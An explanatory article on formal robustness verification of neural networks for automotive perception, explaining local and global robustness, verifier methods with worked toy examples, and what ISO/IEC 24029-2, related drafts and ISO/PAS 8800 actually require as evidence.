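# Formal robustness verification in ISO/PAS 8800, ISO/IEC 24029-2 and German automotive AI assurance projects

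## Robustness, formal verification and how standards oblige

Formal robustness verification uses mathematics to prove that a neural network's output stays acceptable for every input in a stated set. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to example data rather than from rules written by an engineer. Carmakers use such networks to find pedestrians, lanes and traffic signs in camera images. A small change to an image can make a network give a different answer, so a manufacturer needs evidence that the network keeps working when the light shifts or the sensor adds noise. This evidence usually comes from tests, but a proof could also provide it.

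Whether anyone must supply a robustness proof, as opposed to whether one is worth having, depends on a few documents from ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission), and often on a single verb in them. ISO sells the full texts, so claims about what a clause requires often rest on a draft or a summary. An example below shows why differences from the published text matter.

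### Local and global robustness

In its technical report ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, ISO/IEC (2021) calls an AI system robust if it keeps performing as well as before "under any circumstances". Nobody can prove anything about "any circumstances", so researchers prove something much narrower. Treat the network as a function N that takes a list of numbers x, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a label such as "car". Fix one image x and a small distance ε. The network is *locally robust* at x if

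for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: N(x′) = N(x).

The expression ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the altered image and the original. A common choice of distance is the largest change in any single pixel value, so ε = 2/255 lets every value rise or fall by up to two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A transformation can also define the set. Clause 5.1 of the published ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) gives the example of a car image rotated by up to 5 degrees.

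The formula requires only that the label stay the same, whether or not it is correct. A network that labels an image of a lorry "sky", and does the same for every slightly altered version, is locally robust at that image. This is why the ISO/IEC example starts from an image that the network classified correctly.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, listed two drawbacks of this definition. First, the guarantee holds around one input and need not carry over to unchecked inputs. Second, someone must choose ε for each input, because an image near the border between two labels can reasonably tolerate less change than one far from it.

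*Global robustness* is a robustness property that holds over the whole permitted input domain. Requiring the formula above at every x is far too strong, because in a connected domain only a network that gives every input the same label can satisfy it. Any two images in such a domain can be linked by a chain of images in which each is at most ε from the next. The formula doesn't allow the label to change between neighbouring images, so the first and last must have the same label. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) contains a version of this point that allows for ties between labels, where the property "hardly ever happens at all".

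Katz and colleagues therefore bounded the change in the network's confidence instead. Write C(x, ℓ) for the score that the network gives to label ℓ on input x, and D for the input domain. The network is globally robust if

for all x₁, x₂ in D with ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ε, and every label ℓ: |C(x₁, ℓ) − C(x₂, ℓ)| < δ.

This definition allows the label to change at a border between classes, as long as the scores do not jump. It is harder to verify because neither input is fixed, so the verifier has to reason about two copies of the network at once, over a large region instead of a small neighbourhood. In 2017 Katz and colleagues could check local robustness for networks with several hundred nodes, but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen. Verifiers can now handle larger networks, but *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) still treats global robustness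 as a separate problem because it relates several runs of the network to one another. In *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) built a dedicated verifier for global robustness because local results do not generalize to unseen inputs.

Global properties are also hard to specify for a car's camera, a problem that faster computers do not solve. According to clause 5.1 of ISO/IEC 24029-2, such properties are easier to specify where each input has a meaning, as in aircraft collision avoidance, where an engineer can state the valid range of each quantity. A single pixel has no such meaning, and it is hard to see how anyone would define the set of all street scenes in pixel values. Most of the available proofs for perception are therefore local.

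### Tests, proofs and the three results

A test runs the network on a sample of inputs and counts the failures, but a sample can cover only a tiny part of a neighbourhood. CIFAR-10, for example, is a research collection of photographs of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers per photograph. If each number may change by up to two steps either way, it can take five values, and the neighbourhood of one photograph contains 5³⁰⁷² images, a number with more than 2,100 digits. A million tests may give good statistical evidence of how often the network fails, but they leave practically all of this neighbourhood unexamined and cannot rule out a failure in it.

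A verifier calculates with the whole set at once. Consider a toy network with one input x between −1 and 1. Let m be the lead of the right label's score over its only rival, so that the label is safe wherever m is above zero, and suppose

m = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

ReLU, the most common building block of such networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Each ReLU term here lies between 0 and 1, so a verifier that bounds them separately gets a lower bound for m of 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is too low to prove the property, but it doesn't refute it either, because the two terms are never positive together and so no input gives −0.5. If the verifier splits the input range at zero, the second term is 0 on the right half, and m is at least 0.5 there. The same bound holds on the left half by symmetry, which proves the property.

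Researchers call this alternation of bounding and splitting branch and bound, and *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) presents it as the common pattern of the best current verifiers. Its drawback is that splitting on n ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ cases.

A verification run can therefore end in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result, according to the introduction to ISO/IEC 24029-2. A counterexample is a specific input in the set for which the property fails. An inconclusive result is not evidence of either safety or danger.

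How far to trust these results depends on whether the verifier is sound and whether it is complete. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines a verifier as *sound* if everything it proves is true, and *complete* if it can prove everything that is true. A sound but incomplete verifier never misses a violation, but it may raise false alarms or give up, as the first attempt on the toy network did. A complete one always reaches a proof or a counterexample if given unlimited time. According to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), complete verifiers are limited by their exponential running time, and incomplete ones lose too much precision on deep networks.

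Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on a network trained specifically to be easy to certify. It labelled 83.54% of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per photograph and ε = 2/255, the verifier α,β-CROWN proved local robustness for 66.04% and ran out of time on 6.58%. If the timeouts all fell on correctly labelled photographs, as one would expect, about 11% of the photographs would count as successes in an ordinary accuracy test even though a tiny change could make the network mislabel them.

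A verification tool can be unsound even when its algorithm is sound, because software has bugs. In the same competition, 8 of 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to back up a claimed violation with a valid counterexample. Among these eight, the counts ranged from 1, for tools including the winner, to 955, for a tool that its developer describes as an early implementation. It matters for safety evidence that anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, whereas a proof usually comes as a bare verdict, so the reader has to trust the tool. Ladner and colleagues give as a longer-term goal proofs that a second program could check. They also point out that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic while real networks compute with rounded numbers, so the verdict can depend on numerical details of the machine when the result is very close to a border.

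### How an ISO document obliges anyone

Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives (ISO/IEC, 2021), which sets the drafting rules for all these documents, states that a document imposes no obligation on anyone to follow it, though legislation or a contract can. A carmaker may, for instance, write conformity with a standard into its contract with a supplier. The document does specify what a company has to do if it wants to claim conformity, using verbs with set meanings.

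| Verb | What it expresses | Effect on a claim of conformity |
|---|---|---|
| shall | requirement | no deviation possible |
| should | recommendation | the claim survives if the user chooses otherwise |
| may | permission | the user is free to do it or not |
| can | possibility or capability | none: it states what is possible |

"Must" is reserved for constraints from outside the document, such as laws of nature. (The drafting rules offer the example that all fish must maintain a balance of salt and water.)

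The wording of an obligation can change between a draft and the published standard. The 2022 draft of ISO/IEC 24029-2 states that a domain "needs to be" determined by clearly defined attributes to be of practical use. The 2023 standard replaces "needs to be" with "shall be", so anyone quoting the draft would present a requirement as advice.

Whether a sentence in a standard is binding depends on where it appears as well as on its verb. *Normative* text can contain requirements for conformity, while *informative* text is there to help the reader. An informative annex may use "shall" to describe an optional test method, but a user can claim conformity without following any of the annex. Notes and examples cannot contain requirements.

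Whether a document can contain requirements also depends on its type. An International Standard can contain them. Under Part 1 of the Directives, the procedural rules issued by ISO/IEC (2026), a Technical Report must be entirely informative, so it cannot contain requirements or even recommendations. A Publicly Available Specification (PAS) may contain normative text, but it is published to meet an urgent market need and requires approval by a simple majority of the participating members who vote. Within six years, ISO must convert it into another type of document or withdraw it.

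### The documents and the assurance argument

Two older standards divide vehicle safety between them. The ISO 26262 series covers malfunctions, such as a failed chip or a software bug. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, where everything runs as built but the result is still dangerous. Most questions about robustness fall under ISO 21448, as when a detector loses a pedestrian in low sun even though no part is broken.

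ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, tailors or extends both for AI in series production road vehicles. In its introduction, ISO (2024) explains that AI's uses are too varied and the technology changes too quickly for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk. The document therefore concentrates on the principles behind a project-specific assurance argument. As a PAS, it can remain valid until the end of 2030 at the latest, and ISO's catalogue entry (2024) already marks it for revision.

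An *assurance argument*, also called a safety argumentation or assurance case, is a structured line of reasoning that links a safety claim to the evidence for it. The top-level claim might be that a pedestrian detector poses no unreasonable risk on the roads and in the weather it was designed for. Narrower claims support it, for example that camera noise up to a certain level does not make the detector miss a pedestrian. These claims rest on evidence such as test results, analyses, records and possibly a proof. Every link can be challenged, and even a flawless proof adds little if it models noise unlike that of the real camera.

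The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks in any industry. Part 1, the Technical Report that supplied the definition of robustness above, sorts assessment methods into statistical, formal and empirical ones. It treats each as a partial indicator that targets a different aspect of robustness. Part 2, a published International Standard, covers formal methods, and Part 3, on statistical methods, is a draft (ISO/IEC, 2025). Part 2 introduces formal methods as "complementary" to others, and Part 3 uses the same word to introduce statistical methods.

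KI Absicherung (roughly "AI assurance") was a publicly funded German research project in which carmakers, suppliers and research institutes worked out how to argue that a neural network for detecting pedestrians is safe. Its results are not binding, but they are evidence of what the German industry and its researchers thought a convincing safety argument needs.

### Required, complementary or optional

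These rules can be used to classify any piece of evidence under a given document. Evidence is *required* if conformity fails without it, *complementary* if the document assigns it a role alongside other evidence, and *optional* if a user may omit it without justification.

The labels can overlap. "Complementary" describes a method's role, and a complementary method can also be optional. A method that appears only in a sentence with "can" is usually both. If users must give a reason for omitting a method, it is not optional in this sense, although they can still conform without it.

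Requirements can also be conditional, applying only to users who make a particular claim. Under clause 5.3.1 of ISO/IEC 24029-2, for example, a user who sets out to prove that a network keeps performing on noisy inputs "shall" express a stability property, meaning a statement of how far the output stays the same as the inputs vary. A company that only runs tests, and claims only test results, has no obligation under this clause.

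## What ISO/IEC 24029-2 says about proving robustness

The introduction to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), the published text of Part 2, makes the case for proofs in two sentences. Statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance under varying conditions, "but proving it requires some form of formal analysis". Formal methods "can be complementary to other methods" and so increase trust in a network's robustness.

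The original project proposal, which ISO/IEC circulated under the working title "Formal methods methodology", gives fuller reasons for using formal methods. A very small change to an input can drastically change what a neural network does, and a network that performs well on some inputs may not perform well on others. Testing every input is infeasible, and the input domain is often open-ended. Statistical and empirical methods can therefore provide a first framework for validation, while formal methods establish properties "proven true on whole domains and not just isolated inputs".

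This is a good argument, but it concerns what proofs can do, and the proposal then goes straight to how engineers should produce them. Engineers have to ask which property the system should have, how to state it in terms that formal methods can prove, how to express the proved property at a higher level, and which method suits it. These questions arise only after someone has decided to use formal methods.

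### From a domain to a verdict

A user of the standard describes the domain, picks a property, states it as a criterion that a tool can check, and chooses a method. A made-up pedestrian detector with only two inputs is enough to follow these steps. Let x₁ be the brightness of an upright figure in the headlights and x₂ the brightness of the background, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The detector computes

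h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

m = h₁ − h₂ − 0.1

and reports a pedestrian wherever the margin m is above zero. Here h₁ measures contrast, and h₂ is a penalty for glare. For a figure of brightness 0.8 against a background of 0.3, h₁ is 0.5 and h₂ is 0.1, so m is 0.3 and the detector correctly reports a pedestrian.

In the standard, a *domain* is the set of possible inputs, described by attributes of the environment. One example is face capture, where the attributes include a face size of at least 40 by 40 pixels. Clause 5.2 requires attributes to be clearly defined but only recommends bounding them. The toy detector has two attributes. A user who wants a proof for scenes close to (0.8, 0.3) could let each vary by 0.1 in either direction.

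The resulting set isn't a "bounded domain" under definition 3.3. That term is reserved for finite sets, and these intervals contain infinitely many numbers. The set does meet the weaker requirement in 5.2 that each input have a finite number of attributes, since each input here has two.

Suppose the user chooses *stability* as the property. Clause 5.3.2 requires a stability criterion to define at least the domain, the outputs and the expected property. For the detector these are:

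- Domain: 0.7 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.9 and 0.2 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.4.
- Outputs: "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian".
- Expected property: the output is "pedestrian" for every input in the domain, so m > 0 throughout.

The user needs to know beforehand that "pedestrian" is the right answer everywhere in the domain. Clause 5.3.2 states this need for prior information, which can come from the developer or a simulation.

A verifier might start by bounding each part of the network separately. The contrast h₁ lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies between −0.1 and 0.3, so the glare h₂ lies between 0 and 0.3. Combining the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂ gives m ≥ 0.3 − 0.3 − 0.1 = −0.1, which is inconclusive. No actual scene combines these two extremes, because h₁ reaches its minimum only when the figure is darkest and h₂ reaches its maximum only when the figure is brightest.

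Splitting on the second ReLU removes the contradiction:

- If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, then h₂ = 0 and m = x₁ − x₂ − 0.1, which is at least 0.7 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.2.
- If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, then m = (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 0.1 = 0.9 − 2x₂, which is at least 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1.

So m is at least 0.1 everywhere in the domain, and the criterion holds. In the second case the verifier has to combine the two formulas so that x₁ cancels, because bounding h₁ and h₂ separately would give −0.1 again.

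If each input may move by 0.2 instead, the domain includes the scene (0.6, 0.5). There h₁ and h₂ are both 0.1, so m = −0.1 and the detector misses the pedestrian, which makes this scene a counterexample.

Both questions so far have a yes or no answer, which clause 5.3.1 calls the closed-end form. In the open-ended form, the answer is the largest stable domain. If each input can change by up to r, with r no larger than 0.2, the same split gives a lowest margin of 0.3 − 2r. The detector is therefore stable for every r below 0.15, and at exactly 0.15 the margin can drop to zero.

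ISO/IEC's argument about statistics is easy to check on this network. With r = 0.151, the detector fails when the background is brighter than 0.45, or in about one scene in 300 if all scenes in the domain are equally likely. A thousand random tests have roughly a 4% chance of missing all these failures. With r = 0.149, there are no failures. A tester who sees no failures in a thousand tests cannot tell which of the two domains the scenes came from, but the calculation distinguishes them.

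### Sensitivity, relevance and reachability

Stability suits classifiers, whose label should not change. For networks that output a number, such as a distance, ISO/IEC considers a *sensitivity* criterion especially suitable. It sets a threshold for how much the output may vary over the domain. With changes of up to 0.1, the detector's margin stays between 0.1 and 0.5, so it moves by at most 0.2 from its original value of 0.3. The detector therefore meets a threshold of 0.2 but not one of 0.15, although the label is "pedestrian" throughout.

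In the published standard, the note to the definition of sensitivity contradicts the definition itself. It describes a more sensitive network as "less likely" to change its outputs when input changes are informative. The note in the 2022 draft correctly described sensitivity as "responding to change when input change is informative". The published note sets no requirement, but it could confuse a user who first meets the term there.

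A *relevance* property concerns how the inputs rank by their influence on the output. ISO/IEC gives the example of checking whether the pixels that matter most for identifying a vehicle lie on its wheels. The toy detector does badly on this kind of property. Around the original scene m = 0.9 − 2x₂, so m depends only on the background, and a small change in the figure's brightness has no effect. Most engineers would find that worrying in a pedestrian detector, even with a proof of stability.

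Clause 5.5.1 recommends a relevance property wherever the network performs a task that a human can do, which surely includes spotting pedestrians. The purpose is to check that the network performs well for the right reasons, so that its robustness is "justified and not just asserted". ISO/IEC acknowledges that experts can disagree about the results, since two networks with very different orderings can both be acceptable. It recommends agreeing on a way to resolve such conflicts, for example by a vote. A person can also check relevance by hand, so a relevance check need not produce a mathematical proof.

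*Reachability* is the only one of the four properties that covers a sequence of decisions rather than single inputs and outputs. The user names failure states that the system must avoid, or goal states that it must reach, and supplies a model of how each action changes the surroundings. In ISO/IEC's example, a network for avoiding aircraft collisions must never reach a set of collision states. The result is yes or no if the environment model is deterministic, and a probability if it includes chance. For a car, the user would have to model the braking, the road and what other people do.

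### Choosing a method

Clause 6.2 covers solvers, abstract interpretation, reachability analysis and model checking. A *solver* receives the network and the property as a set of constraints. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver searches the domain for an input with m ≤ 0. Such an input is a counterexample, and showing that none exists proves the property.

A MILP solver (for mixed-integer linear programming) looks for the smallest possible m instead. It needs linear constraints, and a ReLU that may or may not be active isn't linear, so each of these gets a variable a that is either 0 or 1. With z = x₁ + x₂ − 1, which lies between −0.1 and 0.3 in the smaller domain, the constraints for h₂ are

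h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ z, h₂ ≤ 0.3a, h₂ ≤ z + 0.1(1 − a).

Setting a = 1 forces h₂ to equal z, and setting a = 0 forces h₂ to be zero. The solver covers both cases, either by solving each or by ruling one out, and returns the exact minimum of 0.1.

*Abstract interpretation* replaces the exact set of values at each point of the network with a simpler set that contains it. The separate bounds on h₁ and h₂ were its crudest version. A better version preserves some of h₂'s dependence on the inputs by using a linear upper bound, h₂ ≤ 0.75(z + 0.1), which holds over the range of z. Substituting this bound gives m ≥ 0.25x₁ − 1.75x₂ + 0.575, which is at least 0.05 in the domain. This proves the property without splitting, although 0.05 is below the true minimum of 0.1.

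The lecture slides in lattice-land's *Neural network verification by abstract interpretation* classify abstract interpretation as sound but incomplete. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) presents a tool that uses several abstractions to find every output a network can produce from a given set of inputs. PyRAT came second in the 2024 verification competition.

*Reachability analysis* repeats this kind of calculation in a loop. From a set of starting states, the tool works out every action the network could choose, then every state those actions could lead to, and so on, and checks whether a failure state ever appears. *Model checking* explores the states of a system described by a finite model. Definition 3.16 in the published standard defines model checking as "formal expression of a theory", but that phrase describes a model, and in the draft it was the definition of "model".

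Which method works also depends on how the network is built. According to clause 6.1.1, solvers suit networks made of ReLUs and other piecewise linear parts, and networks with binary activations can be turned into an exact logical formula. For recurrent networks, which carry information from one input to the next, an engineer can train a simpler "shadow model" that approximates the network and run model checking on that.

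The introduction calls for a model that precisely captures all possible behaviours of the system, but the shadow model is an approximation. If the model checker finds a violation, the engineer can replay it on the real network. If it finds none, the proof applies to the real network only as far as the approximation is faithful.

The introduction also describes formal methods as applicable to all types of neural networks, despite problems of scale. Clause 6.1.1.5 is more cautious about transformers, a common design in which every part of the input can influence every other part. It identifies the self-attention layers that allow this as the hardest parts to verify, and cites a method that breaks each layer into smaller steps, such as linear transformations and operations on single values. Even if formal methods are applicable to a carmaker's transformer-based detector, a verifier may therefore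 not finish checking it.

### Proofs during the life cycle

Clause 7 assigns these methods to stages in the life of a network. The public preview of the standard gives only the clause's headings. The headings under design and development are "Identifying the recognized features" and "Checking separability". Those under verification and validation, where a safety engineer would expect to find most of the evidence, are "Covering parts of the input domain" and "Measuring perturbation impact".

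The toy detector shows how a proof might cover only part of a domain. When each input may move by 0.2, the criterion fails for the domain as a whole. If the user cuts the domain at a background brightness of 0.4, the darker part has a margin of at least 0.1 everywhere, so a verifier can prove it safe. That part makes up three quarters of the domain, and the counterexample lies in the rest. This result is much more useful than a bare failure, because the engineer can see where to collect more data or where the car should rely on another sensor. However, three quarters of the domain isn't necessarily three quarters of actual scenes, since the bright part could be the usual case on a well-lit street.

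For the impact of perturbations, the University of York describes a way to use verification tools on one input feature at a time. The tool finds the smallest change in the feature that alters the prediction, and proves that smaller changes do not. An asymmetric version treats increases and decreases separately. Applied to the detector at (0.8, 0.3), it gives quite different tolerances for the two inputs:

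| Input changed alone | Increase | Decrease |
|---|---|---|
| Figure brightness x₁ | safe up to the maximum of 1 | safe for any drop smaller than 0.4 |
| Background brightness x₂ | safe for any rise smaller than 0.15 | safe down to 0 |

An engineer could compare these tolerances with the changes that real cameras and street lamps produce. If the background brightens by 0.15 when a car drives under a lamp, the engineer would have a reason to reject the detector.

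A proof can also become invalid after testing, when a company moves the network onto the chip in the car, because the chip often stores numbers less precisely. Clause 7.4 of Part 2 covers deployment, and the draft of Part 3 refers to it for details on changes in arithmetic and reordered calculations.

Suppose the car's chip can store only multiples of one eighth, so the constant 0.1 in the detector becomes 0.125 and every margin falls by 0.025. The detector is still provably robust to changes of up to 0.1, with a margin of at least 0.075. For changes of up to 0.14, the proved margin drops from 0.02 to −0.005, so the detector in the car can miss a pedestrian even though the developer's proof for the original detector was correct.

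Clause 7.5, on operation and monitoring, has the headings "Robustness on a domain of operation" and "Changes in robustness". A proof doesn't cover scenes outside its domain, so somebody has to check that the network is still operating inside it. If a manufacturer proves a property for dry roads and then sells the car for use in snow, the proof is still correct but much less useful.

### Whom the requirements bind

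The word "shall" appears sixteen times in clause 5 of the published standard, partly because lists repeat it. The sixteen instances make up nine statements:

| Clause | What shall happen | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | clearly defined attributes determine the domain | anyone who specifies a domain under the standard |
| 5.3.1 | the user expresses a stability property | anyone who wants to prove that a network remains performant with noisy inputs |
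| 5.3.2 | the criterion defines the domain, the outputs and the expected property | anyone who states a stability criterion |
| 5.3.2 | the networks have the same task, and the criterion the same domain and objective | anyone who compares networks by stability |
| 5.4.1 | the analysis covers a domain | anyone who uses sensitivity analysis to find out whether a network stays bounded |
| 5.4.2 | the criterion defines the domain and the thresholds | anyone who states a sensitivity criterion |
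| 5.4.2 | same task, domain and objective | anyone who compares networks by sensitivity |
| 5.5.2 | same task, domain and objective | anyone who compares networks by relevance |
| 5.6.1 | the system avoids failure states or reaches goal states | nobody directly: the verb describes the content of a reachability property |

Nearly all of these nine requirements apply only once someone has decided to prove a property, state a criterion or compare two networks, and they specify how to do it. None requires a proof for a particular kind of network, level of risk or stage of development.

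The requirement in 5.3.1 is only that a user who wants to prove that the detector copes with noise must express a stability property, as in the three-line criterion above. The clause sets no minimum size for the domain and no proportion of images for which the proof must succeed. A company could state the criterion, run a verifier that stops after an hour without a result, and still meet the requirement, even though it had proved nothing about the network's robustness.

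Clause 5.2 is the only requirement whose sentence contains no condition. It still doesn't require anyone to prove anything, because a user can define a domain and then only test within it. The scope of Part 2 is how to "select, apply and manage" formal methods, so a company that uses none has little reason to claim conformity with it.

Clause 5.3.2 provides a better argument against this reading. It recommends a stability criterion wherever a neural network makes decisions, for example in classification and identification. This includes a pedestrian detector, and the recommendation is not limited to users who want a proof. According to the same clause, a stability criterion establishes whether the property holds in the whole domain, not just for a set of examples. Testing can show that the property fails, but it can't confirm that the property holds unless the domain is small enough to test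 completely. A user who follows the recommendation for a camera network will therefore need formal verification, or something very close to it.

This recommendation is the closest clause 5 comes to requiring a developer to provide proof. A user can depart from it and still claim conformity, and the clause states only that formal methods "can" check the criterion.

The conditional reading would be wrong if Clause 7 required a proof before the release of certain networks. The evidence that it doesn't is indirect. The scope is about how to use formal methods, the introduction presents them as complementary, and a summary by iTeh, a shop that sells the standard, refers to the life-cycle material as recommendations. The summary is weak evidence of the clause's exact wording, but it agrees with the published text.

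The changes since the draft also suggest this. The draft that ISO/IEC put to a vote from July to October 2022 stated in clause 5.4.1 that sensitivity analysis "shall be used over a domain" to prove that a network's output "stays bounded". One could read this as requiring sensitivity analysis for any proof of such bounds. The published sentence begins "When a sensitivity analysis is used", so the requirement now applies only to users who have already chosen that kind of analysis.

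Other edits made the standard's wording stricter. In the draft, networks "need to have performed the same tasks" for a fair comparison, while in the standard the corresponding conditions are requirements. Clause 5.2 similarly changed from "needs to be" to "shall be". The recommendation of stability criteria for decision-making became slightly weaker, changing from "especially recommended" to "recommended".

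ISO/IEC also dropped a sentence from the draft's introduction that described the document as a methodology "including recommendations and requirements" on the use of formal methods during the life cycle. That sentence therefore can't be cited as evidence that the published Part 2 requires formal methods. Clause 5 still contains requirements, and has more of them than it did in the draft.

A change in clause 5.1 affects what counts as robust. In the draft, variations in the environment, such as weather or lighting, were typically not expected to change the network's *output*, whereas in the published text they are not expected to change its *robustness*. The new wording is vaguer, but it better suits networks that output a number. For example, a robust network's estimate of a pedestrian's distance should still change when the pedestrian moves.

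### The neighbouring documents

Part 1 of the series, to which ISO/PAS 8800 refers, is an overview. Its contents list includes the heading "Conduct the testing using formal methods", with separate entries for solvers, optimization and abstract interpretation. All three are used to prove a "maximum stable space", which corresponds to the open-ended question about the detector, whose answer was 0.15. A separate clause covers empirical methods such as field trials and benchmarking. Part 1 included the main proof techniques three years before ISO/PAS 8800, but as options for readers to choose from.

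ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 covers the verification and validation of AI systems in general, including by formal methods. ISO/IEC (2025) listed it as a draft Technical Specification. A sales summary of that draft lists ISO 26262 among the safety standards that recommend formal verification for safety-critical software. This is some support for using proofs in cars, but it is second-hand, and ISO 26262 was not written for trained networks. The summary's descriptions of other standards also need some caution, because it describes ISO/IEC 24029-1 as addressing "formal assessment" of robustness, although that part also covers statistical and empirical methods.

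Part 3, on statistical methods, is the closest counterpart to Part 2. The text dated 8 December 2025 was a Draft International Standard, so its contents may change. According to the draft, formal methods can demonstrate robustness under "locally varying conditions", and statistical methods can explore those conditions more widely. The draft acknowledges that its approach to estimating the probability of failure isn't sound, whereas formal verification can be, but the approach can explore the entire input space and still find counterexamples.

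The two parts also set different standards for success. In the draft of Part 3, the user fixes a threshold in advance, and a system "shall be considered robust" for a property if its measured failure rate is below that threshold. With changes of up to 0.151, the detector fails on about one scene in 300, so a statistical assessment with a 1% threshold would normally pass it. A stability criterion under Part 2 would reject it because of a single failing scene. Both results are correct, because the first concerns how often the detector fails and the second concerns whether it can fail at all.

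According to a note in the draft, formal methods require a detailed specification of the expected response, while some statistical methods do not, because the test data capture the expectation implicitly. This is an advantage for statistical methods, since collecting photographs of pedestrians in the rain is much easier than defining rain in pixel values. Formal methods have the advantage for reachability, because sampling can miss the rare sequence of decisions that leads to a failure state, and the probability of having missed one is difficult to estimate. The draft therefore recommends statistical methods for this property only when the network's output space is small enough.

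A company that only tests might still need Part 2, because the draft of Part 3 lists it as a normative reference, which means that some or all of its content counts as a requirement of Part 3. But the draft refers to Part 2 only for more on domains, expected behaviour and changes of arithmetic during deployment. It requires a user who assesses such a change to take its effects into account, where applicable, but recommends statistical methods for doing so. A company could follow all of these references without proving anything about its network.

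## What ISO/PAS 8800 asks for as evidence

A carmaker that follows ISO/PAS 8800 has to argue that the AI in a particular vehicle is safe, but largely decides for itself which evidence that argument needs. ISO's reason is that AI has varied uses and changes quickly. This can be developed into a good case against requiring everyone to use formal verification.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is not restricted to particular AI methods or vehicle functions. It covers a camera network that detects pedestrians. It also covers an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance, which ISO 21448 does not cover.

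ISO could have required a proof of local robustness for both the engine controller and the pedestrian detector. The controller probably has a few inputs with physical meanings, so an engineer could state a sensible property and perhaps prove it. For the detector, the verifier might run out of time, and ISO would have to decide how large an input change, ε, the network must tolerate. A fixed ε that suited one camera would be wrong for another. Without a fixed ε, a company could prove robustness to changes too small to matter and still claim conformity. The requirement could even make cars less safe if companies chose a worse network because verifiers can handle it.

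An assurance argument avoids these problems. The company states what must be true of its product, chooses evidence for it and defends that choice to an assessor. A proof of robustness to noise may be the best evidence if the main danger is noise from a cheap sensor, but it is of almost no use if the main danger is a type of road sign that was missing from the training data.

Nobody knows in advance how much evidence is enough. O’Brien (2025), in *AI & Safety in Automotive Applications*, a talk from the certification company exida, calls ISO/PAS 8800 "open ended". Companies can develop their own techniques, but the industry has not yet agreed on how to demonstrate that the risk is acceptable. 陳 (2025), in *「ISO/PAS 8800 道路車輛－安全與人工智慧」簡介*, a Taiwanese legal researcher's introduction to the document, also lists the lack of widely accepted criteria for evaluating safety as one difficulty of verification.

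A company under pressure may then choose the evidence that is cheapest to produce. For their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) interviewed twelve industry professionals about safety standards in general. One theme was that standards that don't match real work make verification more burdensome and lead to shortcuts.

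### From a safety requirement to evidence

ISO/PAS 8800 contains 49 normative requirements, all in Clauses 7 to 15, and according to Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, a company must fulfil all of them to claim conformity. Clause 5 covers such claims, but its only public headings are "Purpose" and "General requirements", so it is unconfirmed whether the clause allows a company to depart from a requirement by giving a reason.

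The best public account of the requirements is Hawkins (2025), *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, published by BSI, the British standards body. Hawkins belongs to the British committee that mirrors the ISO subcommittee responsible for ISO/PAS 8800. The use case restates 29 requirements as bullet points, under four headings that match the subjects of Clauses 9 to 12: safety requirements, design, data, and verification and validation. None of the 29 mentions formal verification.

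This isn't quite conclusive. Hawkins warns that the use case does not address every requirement, and the bullet points may not correspond one to one with ISO's numbering. If they do, the use case leaves out about 20 requirements, most of which would belong to the clauses on safety management, assurance arguments, safety analysis, operation and development tools. Those clauses are less likely to contain a rule on how to verify a network.

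Producing evidence starts in Clause 9, where the company turns the safety requirements for the whole AI system into more specific ones. Each of these must trace back to a requirement from outside the AI system, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of failure. The company must also define the input space, which plays much the same role as a domain in ISO/IEC 24029-2.

If the AI system meets its requirements in only part of the input space, the company has to report this to the engineers responsible for the surrounding system. A partial proof, like the one for the toy detector's darker scenes, would help them decide where the car needs another sensor.

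Clause 12 covers verification and validation. As Hawkins restates it, the company shall verify the AI system to provide evidence of two things:

- conformity to the AI safety requirements, and
- confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties.

So far a proof would be as acceptable as a test, and for the second item it might be better. But the next requirement is that the company must test both the components it can test alone and the integrated system. Each test case needs pass and fail criteria, and together the test cases must adequately verify the safety requirements within the specified input space.

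A company could therefore meet all eight of the verification and validation requirements in Hawkins's account with tests alone, but not with a proof of robustness alone. Formal verification becomes necessary only if the company's own argument depends on it. For example, a finite sample of tests cannot support the claim that no camera noise below a certain level can make the detector miss a pedestrian. The company must then prove the claim or make a weaker one, such as a low measured failure rate.

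Clause 8 covers the assurance argument, which uses all this evidence. Section 8.5.2 is titled "Categories of evidence" and 8.6 "The role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments", but ISO has not made the text of either section public. According to 陳's summary, an argument can focus on the product, the development process or the factors that affect the remaining risk. These may not be the categories in 8.5.2, because the summary doesn't link them to a numbered clause.

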